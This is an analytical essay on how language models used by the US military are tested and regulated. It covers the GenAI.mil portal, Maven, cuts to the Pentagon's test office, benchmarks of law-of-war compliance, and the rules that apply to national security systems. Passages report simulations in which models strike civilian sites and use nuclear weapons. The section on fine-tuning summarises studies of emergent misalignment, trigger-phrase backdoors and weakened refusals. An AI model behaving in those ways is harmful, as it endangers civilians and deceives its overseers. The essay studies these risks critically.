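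The widest test covers how the whole organisation uses the tool: how many people use it, for which tasks, what they do with the answers, and whether anyone hears about the mistakes. Testers can learn this only by watching real use for months, and by then staff may have found new uses for the tool.

### What the existing checks reach

A model needs security approval before it can join GenAI.mil. Tucker reports that work on a version of ChatGPT for restricted data began in February 2026, about six months before it reached the portal. According to a former defence official, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the NSA looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. The official said staff also try to anticipate users' requests, but did not mention anyone checking whether the model's answers were correct. Like the impact levels, these tests assess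 data protection and do not measure accuracy.

OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Tucker that they do not want to use the portal's models for combat. A narrower test would be reasonable if everyone kept to that, but staff already draft operational estimates on the portal, and ChatGPT and Grok are also available in Maven on classified networks. The portal's approval does not show whether the models are suitable for either use.

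Vendors' safety reports mostly concern the model itself, and their published frameworks indicate which dangers they look for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its 2025 version, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year has a similar list and adds harmful manipulation, while xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control. None has a category for choosing targets or advising a commander. A company may still test these uses, perhaps in secret for the customer, so the frameworks are evidence of priorities but do not prove that no test exists. The launch announcements for the military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, as Tucker and Vincent describe them, cite security clearance but give no accuracy figure for any military task.

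It is also unclear how far a vendor's general test results apply to the military version. A defence official told Tucker that ChatGPT Mil is "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". If only the environment is separate, results for the commercial model still apply to the weights, but if the weights also differ, someone has to repeat the tests on ChatGPT Mil.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main publicly available safety benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models, and found that they concentrate on civilian problems such as toxic language and misinformation. The paper mentions one Army benchmark, MilBench, which tests knowledge of Army subjects but not whether a model keeps to legal limits.

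Operational testing comes closest to actual use, because soldiers try out the equipment in realistic conditions. It is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog POGO.

| Check | Model | Application | Person using it | Organisation's whole use |
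|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security approval | Whether it can leak data or escape | Whether attackers can get in | Access rights only | No |
| Vendor's safety report | Dangerous knowledge and behaviour | Sometimes, for the vendor's own products | Occasionally | No |
| Operational testing | Only as part of a system | Yes | Yes | Partly, through exercises |

Operational testing covers the most, but it was designed for weapons and suits a chatbot portal much less well. Maven recently became a program of record, which probably makes a formal test of it more likely.

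### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen the testing of American weapons for more than four decades. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support within a week. The office had 94 staff before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth wrote in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a Department of Defense memorandum, that a review had found redundant functions, not required by law, that hindered the department in fielding the best systems quickly. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a news report that the testing office's budget would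 fall by 80 per cent.

Some of the posts have since returned. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The team that assesses cyber security fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, but the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors, including the loss of staff.

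GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee programmes. The officers who assess individual programmes said they had received more work, or programmes in fields they did not know. When work on a support contract stopped, they had trouble getting test data for about two months. They also had fewer secure rooms, which makes it harder to oversee classified programmes, and targeting software is usually classified. Some feared the armed services might use the "middle tier", a faster acquisition route, to avoid certain operational tests.

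Language models entered targeting software at about the time the department had the fewest independent people to examine such systems. None of this proves that an AI system has reached the forces with a fault the old office would have caught, and even at full strength that office was not checking chatbots for errors in pay. The Pentagon's digital and AI office had a test team working on AI workflows, but it also ran GenAI.mil and had taken over Maven, so its testers would be judging their own organisation's products.

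### An average that hides the smaller use

Suppose an armed force uses one model for a million office tasks and a thousand targeting tasks in a year. The model gets 1 per cent of the office tasks and 10 per cent of the targeting tasks wrong. The overall error rate is

(10,000 + 100) / (1,000,000 + 1,000) ≈ 1.01%

The model is right about 99 times in 100 on office work, but one in ten of its targeting answers is wrong. An official who sees only the overall figure will think that the model is right about 99 times in 100 on targeting too.

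The average can even improve while targeting gets worse. Suppose that a new version makes slightly fewer office mistakes but twice as many targeting mistakes:

| | Office errors | Targeting errors | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10,000 (1%) | 100 (10%) | 1.01% |
| New version | 9,000 (0.9%) | 200 (20%) | 0.92% |

Random checks would probably miss the problem too. One in 1,000 of this organisation's tasks involves targeting, so about 61 per cent of random samples of 500 tasks would contain no targeting tasks.

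The two kinds of error also differ in severity. If a targeting error counts as a thousand times worse than an office error, the first version's office errors score 10,000 and its targeting errors 100,000. Targeting then accounts for about 1 per cent of the mistakes and 91 per cent of the harm. But the weight of one thousand is arbitrary. Nobody can say how many late benefit payments are as bad as one mistaken air strike, and an organisation that wanted a better score could choose a smaller weight. Reporting each use separately is more honest, with its own number of cases, its error rate and a plain description of what happens when the model is wrong.

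"Office" is also too broad a category, since it covers both award citations and evacuation estimates that staff might draft on GenAI.mil. In targeting, missing a launcher and nominating a farmhouse as a target are different mistakes that harm different people.

Munitions forecasts are rarely exactly right, so they need a different measure, one that shows how far off they are and in which direction. A model that is 20 per cent too low in half the months and 20 per cent too high in the rest has an average error of zero, but planners who relied on it would run short of missiles in the months when it was too low. Such errors might be acceptable in a five-year purchasing forecast, where they cancel out, but not in planning strikes for a particular day.

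Detecting rare errors requires large tests. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake. A pay office has that many settled cases on file, but a targeting cell probably does not.

### Experiments on the choice of targets

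Researchers outside the armed forces have tested models mostly through simulated crises, beginning with two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers changed with details of the scenario. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the two studies are now useful mainly for their methods.

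Drinkall adapted the code of Rivera and colleagues in 2025 to study which targets models choose. In each simulation, one model played all six nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each nation took three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five kinds of military target, five that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as railway stations, and five purely civilian ones, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models:

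| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |

Six nations each take three actions in each of 14 turns, so a simulation has 252 actions. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4 per cent of its actions, and Gemini averaged 0.90, under 0.4 per cent. An error rate per action would make both models look fairly safe, even though Llama attacked a civilian site in two-thirds of its simulations.

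The models also accepted more harm as the simulations went on. Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths from each type of strike on a civilian or shared target, based on real attacks of the same kind. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, a change that a test with a single question would have missed.

These results are better for comparing models than for predicting what any of them would do in a war. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human comparison group. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Gemini and Llama. All three models are also much less advanced than those the Pentagon now uses.

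### Knowing a rule and applying it

GPT-4o did much better in a multiple-choice exam. Johns and colleagues turned passages from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation into 519 questions and gave them to 21 models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had the highest average score, 95.4 per cent, and the weakest model, Mistral 7B, scored 81.1 per cent. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent.

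The same model identified the right rule about 19 times in 20 but bombed civilian sites in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The comparison is loose because the prompts were quite different. Still, the gap is what one would expect if picking out a correct statement about civilian harm is easier than recalling the rule unprompted in the twelfth turn of a simulated war.

The exam also has a smaller version of the averaging problem. Its sample questions include when an attack may go ahead if it will kill 15 civilians and how an ethics official should answer a query about an admiral's or general's financial disclosure. Both count towards the same overall score, though the researchers also report results by category. The models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

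Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *WARBENCH*, which uses open-ended answers. They created 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names and asked nine models for a plan. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the law in 92 per cent of cases where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 per cent. A version of Llama 3.2 small enough for a laptop did so in 31 per cent. Most violations occurred because a model failed to identify that a limit applied, and the most common kind was disproportionate force.

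Three AI models marked the plans, using checklists written by military lawyers. All three were also among the nine models being tested, so small differences between the top scores are weak evidence of which model is best. The gap between 92 and 31 per cent is too wide for bias in the marking to explain easily.

Li and colleagues also compressed the small models by storing their weights less precisely, which saves memory. The small Llama model's legal compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. This matters for Stanley's plan to use smaller models for simpler jobs, because if someone later moves a small model from travel forms to a planning tool, the vendor's results for its large model no longer apply.

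Refusal rates were a poor indicator of legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios and Claude 8.1 per cent, yet Claude's answers complied with the law more often. The leading commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet region. A buyer who counts refusals may mostly be measuring which topics the vendor considers sensitive.

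### Whether a result carries over

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models about 151 scenarios on four nuclear subjects: escalation in a crisis, arms control, other states' weapons programmes, and whether to build a bomb. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to every model five times, which produced 380,560 answers.

Models that behaved alike on one subject often differed on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful in a crisis and never chose to use a nuclear weapon, but it turned down arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. If a model's caution on one nuclear question does not carry over to another, a good record on pay gives little reason to expect a good record on targeting.

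The models also sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. More consistent models were not necessarily more restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis but also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

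These questions have no established correct answers. Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries may be sound strategy. They also have no expert answers to compare with the models', so the study can show that a model is unstable but not that it is wrong.

Time pressure can also change how a model behaves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 was restrained when there was no deadline, and lost every such game against another model. When the scenario set a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won three-quarters of its games, sometimes by launching a nuclear attack. Each model played only 12 games against other models, so these win rates are rough, but the reversal is still a good reason to include deadlines when testing anything meant for a fast campaign.

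Payne also found that no model conceded or withdrew, although both options were available. This may be because of the models themselves or because the game rewarded winning.

### What a simulation cannot show about a command post

In these experiments a model has the power of a head of government, and its decision takes effect at once. In a command post, its output would usually be a summary or a ranked list that other people read. An analyst may recognise a building on the list, a lawyer can ask for another drone pass, and the commander can wait until morning. The same people may also be tired, short of time and used to the software being right. Staff might therefore catch most of a model's mistakes or hardly any, and a simulation without staff does not measure how many they would catch.

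Multiple-choice tests also leave out any response that isn't listed. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 on the other subjects. Usually the answer given instead was to combine the listed options or attach conditions. A real adviser can also ask for more information, which none of the original options allowed.

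Lamparth and colleagues usefully compare experts with models, but a targeting cell consists of people using a model. Together they could perform better than either would alone, or worse if a confidently worded answer from the model leads a good analyst to drop a correct doubt.

An armed force could measure this in an exercise. Two groups of trained staff, one with the model and one without, would each review 200 nominations, 20 of which contain planted faults, such as a site whose classification is years out of date. The organisers would count the faults each group caught and the good nominations it rejected, then repeat the exercise at twice the pace. The XVIII Airborne Corps could also have measured accuracy in its exercises with Maven by planting faults, at little extra cost.

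Even an exercise like this would not reproduce a war, because staff know that nobody will die and probably suspect that the organisers have planted something. It would still be far better evidence about a command post than a test in which a model plays both sides by itself.

### What retraining for one task does to others

A customer can adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, as Scale AI did for Defense Llama. The customer hopes the model will get better at the chosen task and otherwise stay the same.

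In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

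The examples' apparent purpose made a large difference. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code no longer produced the wider effect. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The model then seemed normal in ordinary tests but misbehaved when the phrase was present.

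Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) later reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* with other training material: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about sport. In some cases the models gave harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced the effect to patterns inside the model that resemble a villainous character, and found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it.

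These experiments don't show that an armed force would make a model malicious by training it on targeting doctrine. In the harmful examples, the assistant wronged its own user. A lawful target nomination, with its evidence explained and nearby civilians listed, is closer to the classroom version, which did not make the model malicious. This is a guess from the nearest comparison, because nobody has published the corresponding experiment with military material.

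A less dramatic but more likely side effect of fine-tuning is weaker refusals. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that even harmless training examples could have this effect. An armed force may welcome fewer refusals in targeting, but it might not want the same weights answering questions at a personnel help desk, where a refusal may stop one employee from looking up another's medical history.

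Fine-tuning can also leave old faults in place. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the tendencies in his simulations would survive retraining for military use, because models do not easily unlearn what they learned in their initial training. The practical answer to both problems is to retest the model after every fine-tuning, including on tasks that nobody meant to change. An organisation that uses one model for pay and targeting therefore has reason to retest it on both after fine-tuning it for either.

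### One technology or many

Wood and colleagues object to treating military AI as one subject, so they would expect results to differ this much between uses. They cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity and argues that it makes sense to ask whether a particular machine is acceptable in an army, but not whether electricity is. On this view, an assessor should specify the system and its job before discussing the risks.

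In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that commercial models carry certain risks wherever an armed force uses them. Developers train these models on huge amounts of public text, which an enemy can poison, and the models are widely available, so an enemy can study them for weaknesses. The training data also contains personal information that could help anyone with the model to find and track people. Khlaaf and her co-authors criticise policymakers for concentrating on whether AI could help to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and neglecting its present use in surveillance and targeting. They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial models.

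The two arguments mostly concern different faults. Poisoning affects the shared weights, so if a tester finds it in the model the pay office uses, it is in the targeting cell's model too. Confusing lorries with launchers matters only where the model is used to look for launchers. The electricity comparison works well for that kind of error but badly for poisoning, because a flaw in the power supply affects every machine in the building.

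In their survey, Wood and colleagues classify systems and largely set aside the context of use, though they note that context usually decides whether a use is permissible. This works for GAMECHANGER, which does one job. But a general-purpose model falls under several of their headings at once, and an assessor needs the context to know which set of problems to look for.

The remedy in *Mind the Gap* has serious drawbacks. A force that gave up commercial models would lose the most capable ones, and a model built in-house can also have poisoned data and blind spots. These drawbacks are easier to justify for target nomination than for travel claims. But an office system can also cause harm, since an attacker who gets into the personnel files through a chatbot learns where soldiers serve.

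The sensible course is to test the shared parts once for faults that would affect everyone, then test each use on its own cases. The Pentagon cannot run separate tests for each of the more than 100,000 assistants its staff have built, so somebody has to identify the uses in which a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and the testing has to concentrate on those.

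## American rules: where payroll ends and a national security system begins

The United States has one set of rules for the government's ordinary computer systems and another for national security systems, a legal category that covers most military command, weapons and intelligence software. A payroll assistant normally belongs to the first group and a targeting tool to the second. But the category applies to whole information systems, so a payroll assistant can come under the national security rules when an armed force moves it onto a platform that also serves commanders.

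### Six tests and one exception

Congress defines the category in the U.S. Code's *Title 44*. An information system that a federal agency or its contractor uses or operates is a national security system if it meets any one of six tests. The first five concern its function, operation or use, which must:

1. involve intelligence activities;
2. involve code-making or code-breaking related to national security;
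3. involve command and control of military forces;
4. involve equipment that is an integral part of a weapon; or
5. be critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

The sixth test concerns secrecy. A system also qualifies if procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

Congress made an exception for "routine administrative and business applications (including payroll, finance, logistics, and personnel management applications)", but it applies only to the fifth test. It rules out the argument that payroll is critical to military missions because unpaid soldiers will soon stop fighting. A payroll application on a secret network still meets the sixth test, and one built into a command-and-control platform may still meet the third.

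An earlier version, the U.S. Code's *44 USC 3532*, was less clear. Its exception began "this definition does not apply", which a lawyer could have read as excluding payroll from the category altogether. Congress repealed that version, and the present text, added in 2014, expressly limits the exception to the fifth test. A parallel provision on information technology, the U.S. Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023), does the same.

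Logistics is the hardest of the four named functions to place. Forecasting five years of missile purchases for a budget office is routine logistics, but forecasting Thursday's stocks for a headquarters may be closer to command. In May 2026 Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, told Congress that Indo-Pacific Command is developing a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool to help it manage supplies. Stanley wrote that the tool was "radically expanding" the command's ability to "structure command and control". If that is accurate, the tool meets the third test even though its subject is logistics.

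The word "involves" is also vague, because Congress did not set a minimum level of involvement. GenAI.mil handles no classified information, so it does not meet the sixth test, and most of its work is clerical. But the department has suggested that analysts use it to turn restricted images into memos, which could count as an intelligence activity. On the broadest reading, use by a few analysts could make the whole portal a national security system, even for staff who only use it for travel forms. A reading based on the portal's main function would leave it an ordinary system, which would not account for the analysts' work. Neither result is satisfactory, because each applies one label to a system with many uses.

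### What makes a use "high-impact"

The main rules for AI on ordinary systems are in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept much of the earlier one's structure. The White House was still citing it as a model in June 2026.

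An AI use is "high-impact" under M-25-21 when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and "strategic assets or resources". OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular use is not. The list includes both decisions about federal employees' pay and the use of force "for attack or active defense" that could seriously injure people.

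OMB says that a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a human signature does not by itself take a use out of that category. The classification depends on how much the decision rests on the AI's output. For example, if a model drafts corrections to housing allowances, one clerk might look up each allowance in the regulations and use the draft only to save typing. The output is then probably not a principal basis for her decision. If another clerk signs whatever the model drafts, it probably is. Because both clerks use the same software and produce the same paperwork, an inspector would have to watch them work to tell which use is high-impact.

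A soldier's pay is less clearly on the list than a civilian's, because military service is not employment in the usual sense. But a missing allowance still materially affects a household, so the general definition probably covers it.

For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results;
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not develop the AI must review and a named official must sign to accept the risk;
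- monitor the AI for faults and for changes in how people use it;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate; and
- let users and the public comment, where appropriate.

An agency that cannot see inside a vendor's model may test it by sending it questions and examining the answers. Agencies had a year from April 2025 to adopt these practices, after which they were supposed to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the earlier memorandum also allowed waivers, but agencies now have to disclose them publicly. The chief AI officer's duties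 also include promoting the use of AI, which gives the officer a reason to grant waivers.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) requires contracts for language models to include terms on political neutrality and truthfulness, and requires agencies to give staff a way to report answers that break those terms. These requirements lapse after two years unless OMB extends them. They supplement M-25-21, and agencies must still test a model for a particular job.

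### How far M-25-21 reaches into the Pentagon

M-25-21 applies to the Defense Department as it does to other agencies, with three limits. The department does not have to compile the yearly inventory of AI uses that civilian agencies submit to OMB and publish. Intelligence agencies, including those within the department such as the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, are exempt from the high-impact duties. The memorandum also does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system.

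The last limit depends on where the model runs. The rules cover a language model that answers pay queries on an ordinary system, but not a copy of the same weights on a secret network. This exclusion is reasonable in principle, because OMB cannot ask an armed force to hold a public consultation on its targeting software. OMB also had little choice when the exclusion first appeared, since President Biden's 2023 order on AI had reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum (OMB, 2024).

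OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes attack. But almost any Pentagon system that helps to carry out an attack involves command and control or is part of a weapon, so the exclusion leaves most of these systems to other rules.

It also divides munitions forecasting, and the civilian safeguards would probably not cover the forecast closer to the fighting. Missiles are plausibly "strategic assets", so a five-year forecast that largely determines what the department buys might count as high-impact and need an independent review. The forecast of Thursday's stocks could change which targets a commander attacks, but it would probably run on a classified network and fall outside the memorandum.

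Under OMB's M-25-21, a major change in an AI tool's context, scope or purpose is a "significant modification", even if nobody alters the software. If a colleague takes an assistant that reconciles invoices and uses it for ammunition returns, the old assessment may no longer be valid. The department's chief AI officer must also keep a central record of high-impact uses, despite the exemption from the inventory. However, someone has to notice the new use and report it. OMB also tells agencies to save money by reusing their models, code and "assessments of AI performance", although a test on invoices is poor evidence of how well an assistant will handle ammunition returns.

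### The 2024 memorandum and its repeal

In October 2024, Biden issued the separate memorandum that OMB was waiting for, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25. A companion framework sorted AI uses on national security systems into groups. It prohibited some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It also barred using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained, accountable staff. It allowed a second group of high-impact uses with extra safeguards. Another group concerned the government's own personnel and included some decisions about pay.

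The framework suited mixed deployment fairly well because officials could apply different duties to two uses of one classified system. Some safeguards would still have covered a tool that set employees' pay on a secret network, where M-25-21 does not apply.

President Trump repealed NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The order does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, so neither document is in force in late 2026. Trump gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for those systems, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on using AI in them. The policy is supposed to be as consistent as possible with civilian guidance such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". Depending on how officials apply that phrase, a pay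 tool on a classified network could regain nearly all of the civilian safeguards or very few.

Opinions of the June order depend on what it is compared with. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers the order, together with an executive order on AI security from the same week, more cautious than Trump's 2025 policy. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the order pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Both views have some support in the text. The order keeps a general duty to test AI for reliability and bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but has no list of prohibited military uses like the 2024 framework's.

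The order will probably also increase mixed deployment. It directs national security agencies to make AI technologies available "to support multiple missions where possible", and to set up data and model exchanges that staff can access from several separate networks. It gave officials 120 days to draw up standard testing methods. The order responds to the Anthropic dispute by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects both pay offices and targeting cells from losing their models, but does not help them check whether the models' outputs are correct.

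### What counts as a weapon system

The Pentagon's main rule on AI and lethal force is Directive 3000.09. It dates from 2012, and the current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts.

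Three senior officials must usually approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. Some weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attack are exempt if an operator supervises them. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, expected targets or operating environment change substantially.

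The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, or to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that reads intelligence reports and adds a building to a list of proposed targets does not fire anything, so an official could reasonably conclude that it is not a weapon system and that the directive's tests and reviews do not apply to it.

A good counterargument is that the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to find possible targets and point them out to an operator. If targeting software is connected closely enough to the attacking aircraft or missile, it may be part of such a weapon, and then it needs testing. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, so target-nomination software avoids those reviews on either interpretation, as long as a person really does select the target.

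This last condition is hard to check when an officer approves proposals within seconds. The directive requires clear information about what the system is doing and controls that trained operators can understand, but it sets no minimum time for a decision.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that runs from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap for platforms such as Maven, but it would also make the boundary much harder to draw, because Maven also summarises diplomatic cables and tracks cargo. If all of Maven counted as a weapon, changing a shipping report might count as modifying a weapon. It would be more practical to treat only the functions that propose, rank or assign targets as part of the weapon.

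Trump's June order also told the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. In early September, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* noted that the deadline was about to pass and argued that controls built into the machines would do more good than new definitions. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised text by early December.

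The directive also repeats the department's 2020 AI ethics principles. One of these principles requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and calls for testing within those uses, which fits general-purpose models poorly. A program that counts tanks in photographs can meet that standard, but a chatbot on three million desks can do so only if someone defines its uses separately from the product.

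### The January strategy and the defence bills

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 divides the work differently. Stanley described its plan to spread AI across "warfighting, enterprise, and intelligence functions" through seven leading projects. The warfighting projects include a swarm of semi-autonomous drones and a simulator for developing tactics, and the intelligence projects are meant to remove barriers between military and intelligence data. GenAI.mil falls under enterprise, which mostly means office work.

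These headings describe who a project is for. They do not impose different safety duties, and they are an unreliable guide to risk. Stanley listed AI agents that give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict" among the achievements of the "enterprise" portal. Such an agent might help a student in training or advise an officer who is about to order an attack. An assessor who relied on the heading would treat both uses as office software. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the "any lawful use" order of the same month also implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints on AI.

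Congress has taken more interest in assessment. It used the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets policy for the armed forces, to require the Pentagon to form a team from across the department and develop a common way of assessing AI models. A common method will probably be better at finding faults in shared weights than at finding errors that appear in only one task.

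The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more detailed rules in June 2026, in its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. The draft is not law. It would write the directive's review process into statute and require that people can supervise the systems it covers, intervene, and return them to manual control. Systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, information Central Command could not give about its strikes of February 2024. The department would keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and AI would not be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

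The committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office check these systems. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, or by 80 per cent, according to Warren's letter. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the office could have more systems to test and less money to test them. The House's defence bill addresses nomination software more directly, by extending the directive's rules to target selection.

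### The three tasks under the rules

The table shows how the current public rules probably apply to the three sample tasks. Pay and munitions each appear twice because the result depends on where the work takes place.

| Task and setting | National security system? | M-25-21 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting pay on an ordinary personnel system | No | Applies; high-impact if the decision rests mainly on the model | Does not apply |
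| Correcting pay on a secret network | Yes, because of the classified protection | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Forecasting five years of munitions purchases on an unclassified system | Probably not, as routine logistics | Applies; possibly high-impact | Does not apply |
| Forecasting Thursday's stocks at a headquarters | Probably, through secrecy or command and control | Does not apply | Does not apply |
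| Nominating a target for a commander to approve | Yes | Does not apply | Outside if the software is not a weapon system; otherwise testing but no senior review |

Suppose a headquarters puts all three tasks on one secret platform, with one language model and a separate screen for each task. The platform is a national security system because it serves commanders and is protected by classified procedures. M-25-21 therefore no longer applies to the pay function, even though the soldier, the clerk and the regulation are the same as before. The memorandum no longer requires the army to assess the pay tool's impact, have it independently reviewed, or offer a human review. Target nomination is unaffected because M-25-21 already did not apply to it.

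The soldier would still have some protection. Armed forces have other procedures for disputing pay, and M-25-21 itself allows an agency to use an existing appeals process. National security systems also have their own, often strict, security rules. The soldier would mainly lose independent testing, because nobody outside the pay office would have a clear duty under M-25-21 to check whether the model gets allowances right. The new policy for national security systems could restore that duty if it follows M-25-21 closely.

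The headquarters could avoid the problem by keeping three separate systems that use copies of the same model, so that each falls under the rules for its own work. But an official who wanted fewer rules to follow could use the same freedom to draw boundaries, and describe a pay tool as a small component of a larger command system. This is unlikely to be common, because classified networks are expensive and most pay clerks do not work on them. Office work is more likely to become part of a command system by accident, when a popular command platform gradually takes it on, as Maven has.

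### Sorting by use or by system

M-25-21 classifies AI by use and Directive 3000.09 by system. The definition of a national security system combines the two approaches awkwardly, because a single use can bring the whole system under the definition.

Sorting general-purpose AI by use works better than giving each model a single label. The same model can be used to draft a travel claim or to argue for an air strike, so one label will be too strict for the first task or too lax for the second. Sorting by use also directs testing towards the cases where mistakes matter. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, policy expert Anex-Reis says the single high-impact category will be simpler than the Biden administration's separate categories for safety and rights, because officials have "to make one determination".

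The approach is weak because it depends on someone knowing what the uses are. GenAI.mil's users had built more than 100,000 agents by April 2026. If an official needed 15 minutes to read each agent's instructions and decide whether it was high-impact, reviewing them all would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 people working for a year. A department with three million staff could spare 12 people, but the number of agents was soon in the hundreds of thousands, people edit them, and most questions to a chatbot never become a saved agent. The people who know the uses best also usually want to avoid the paperwork.

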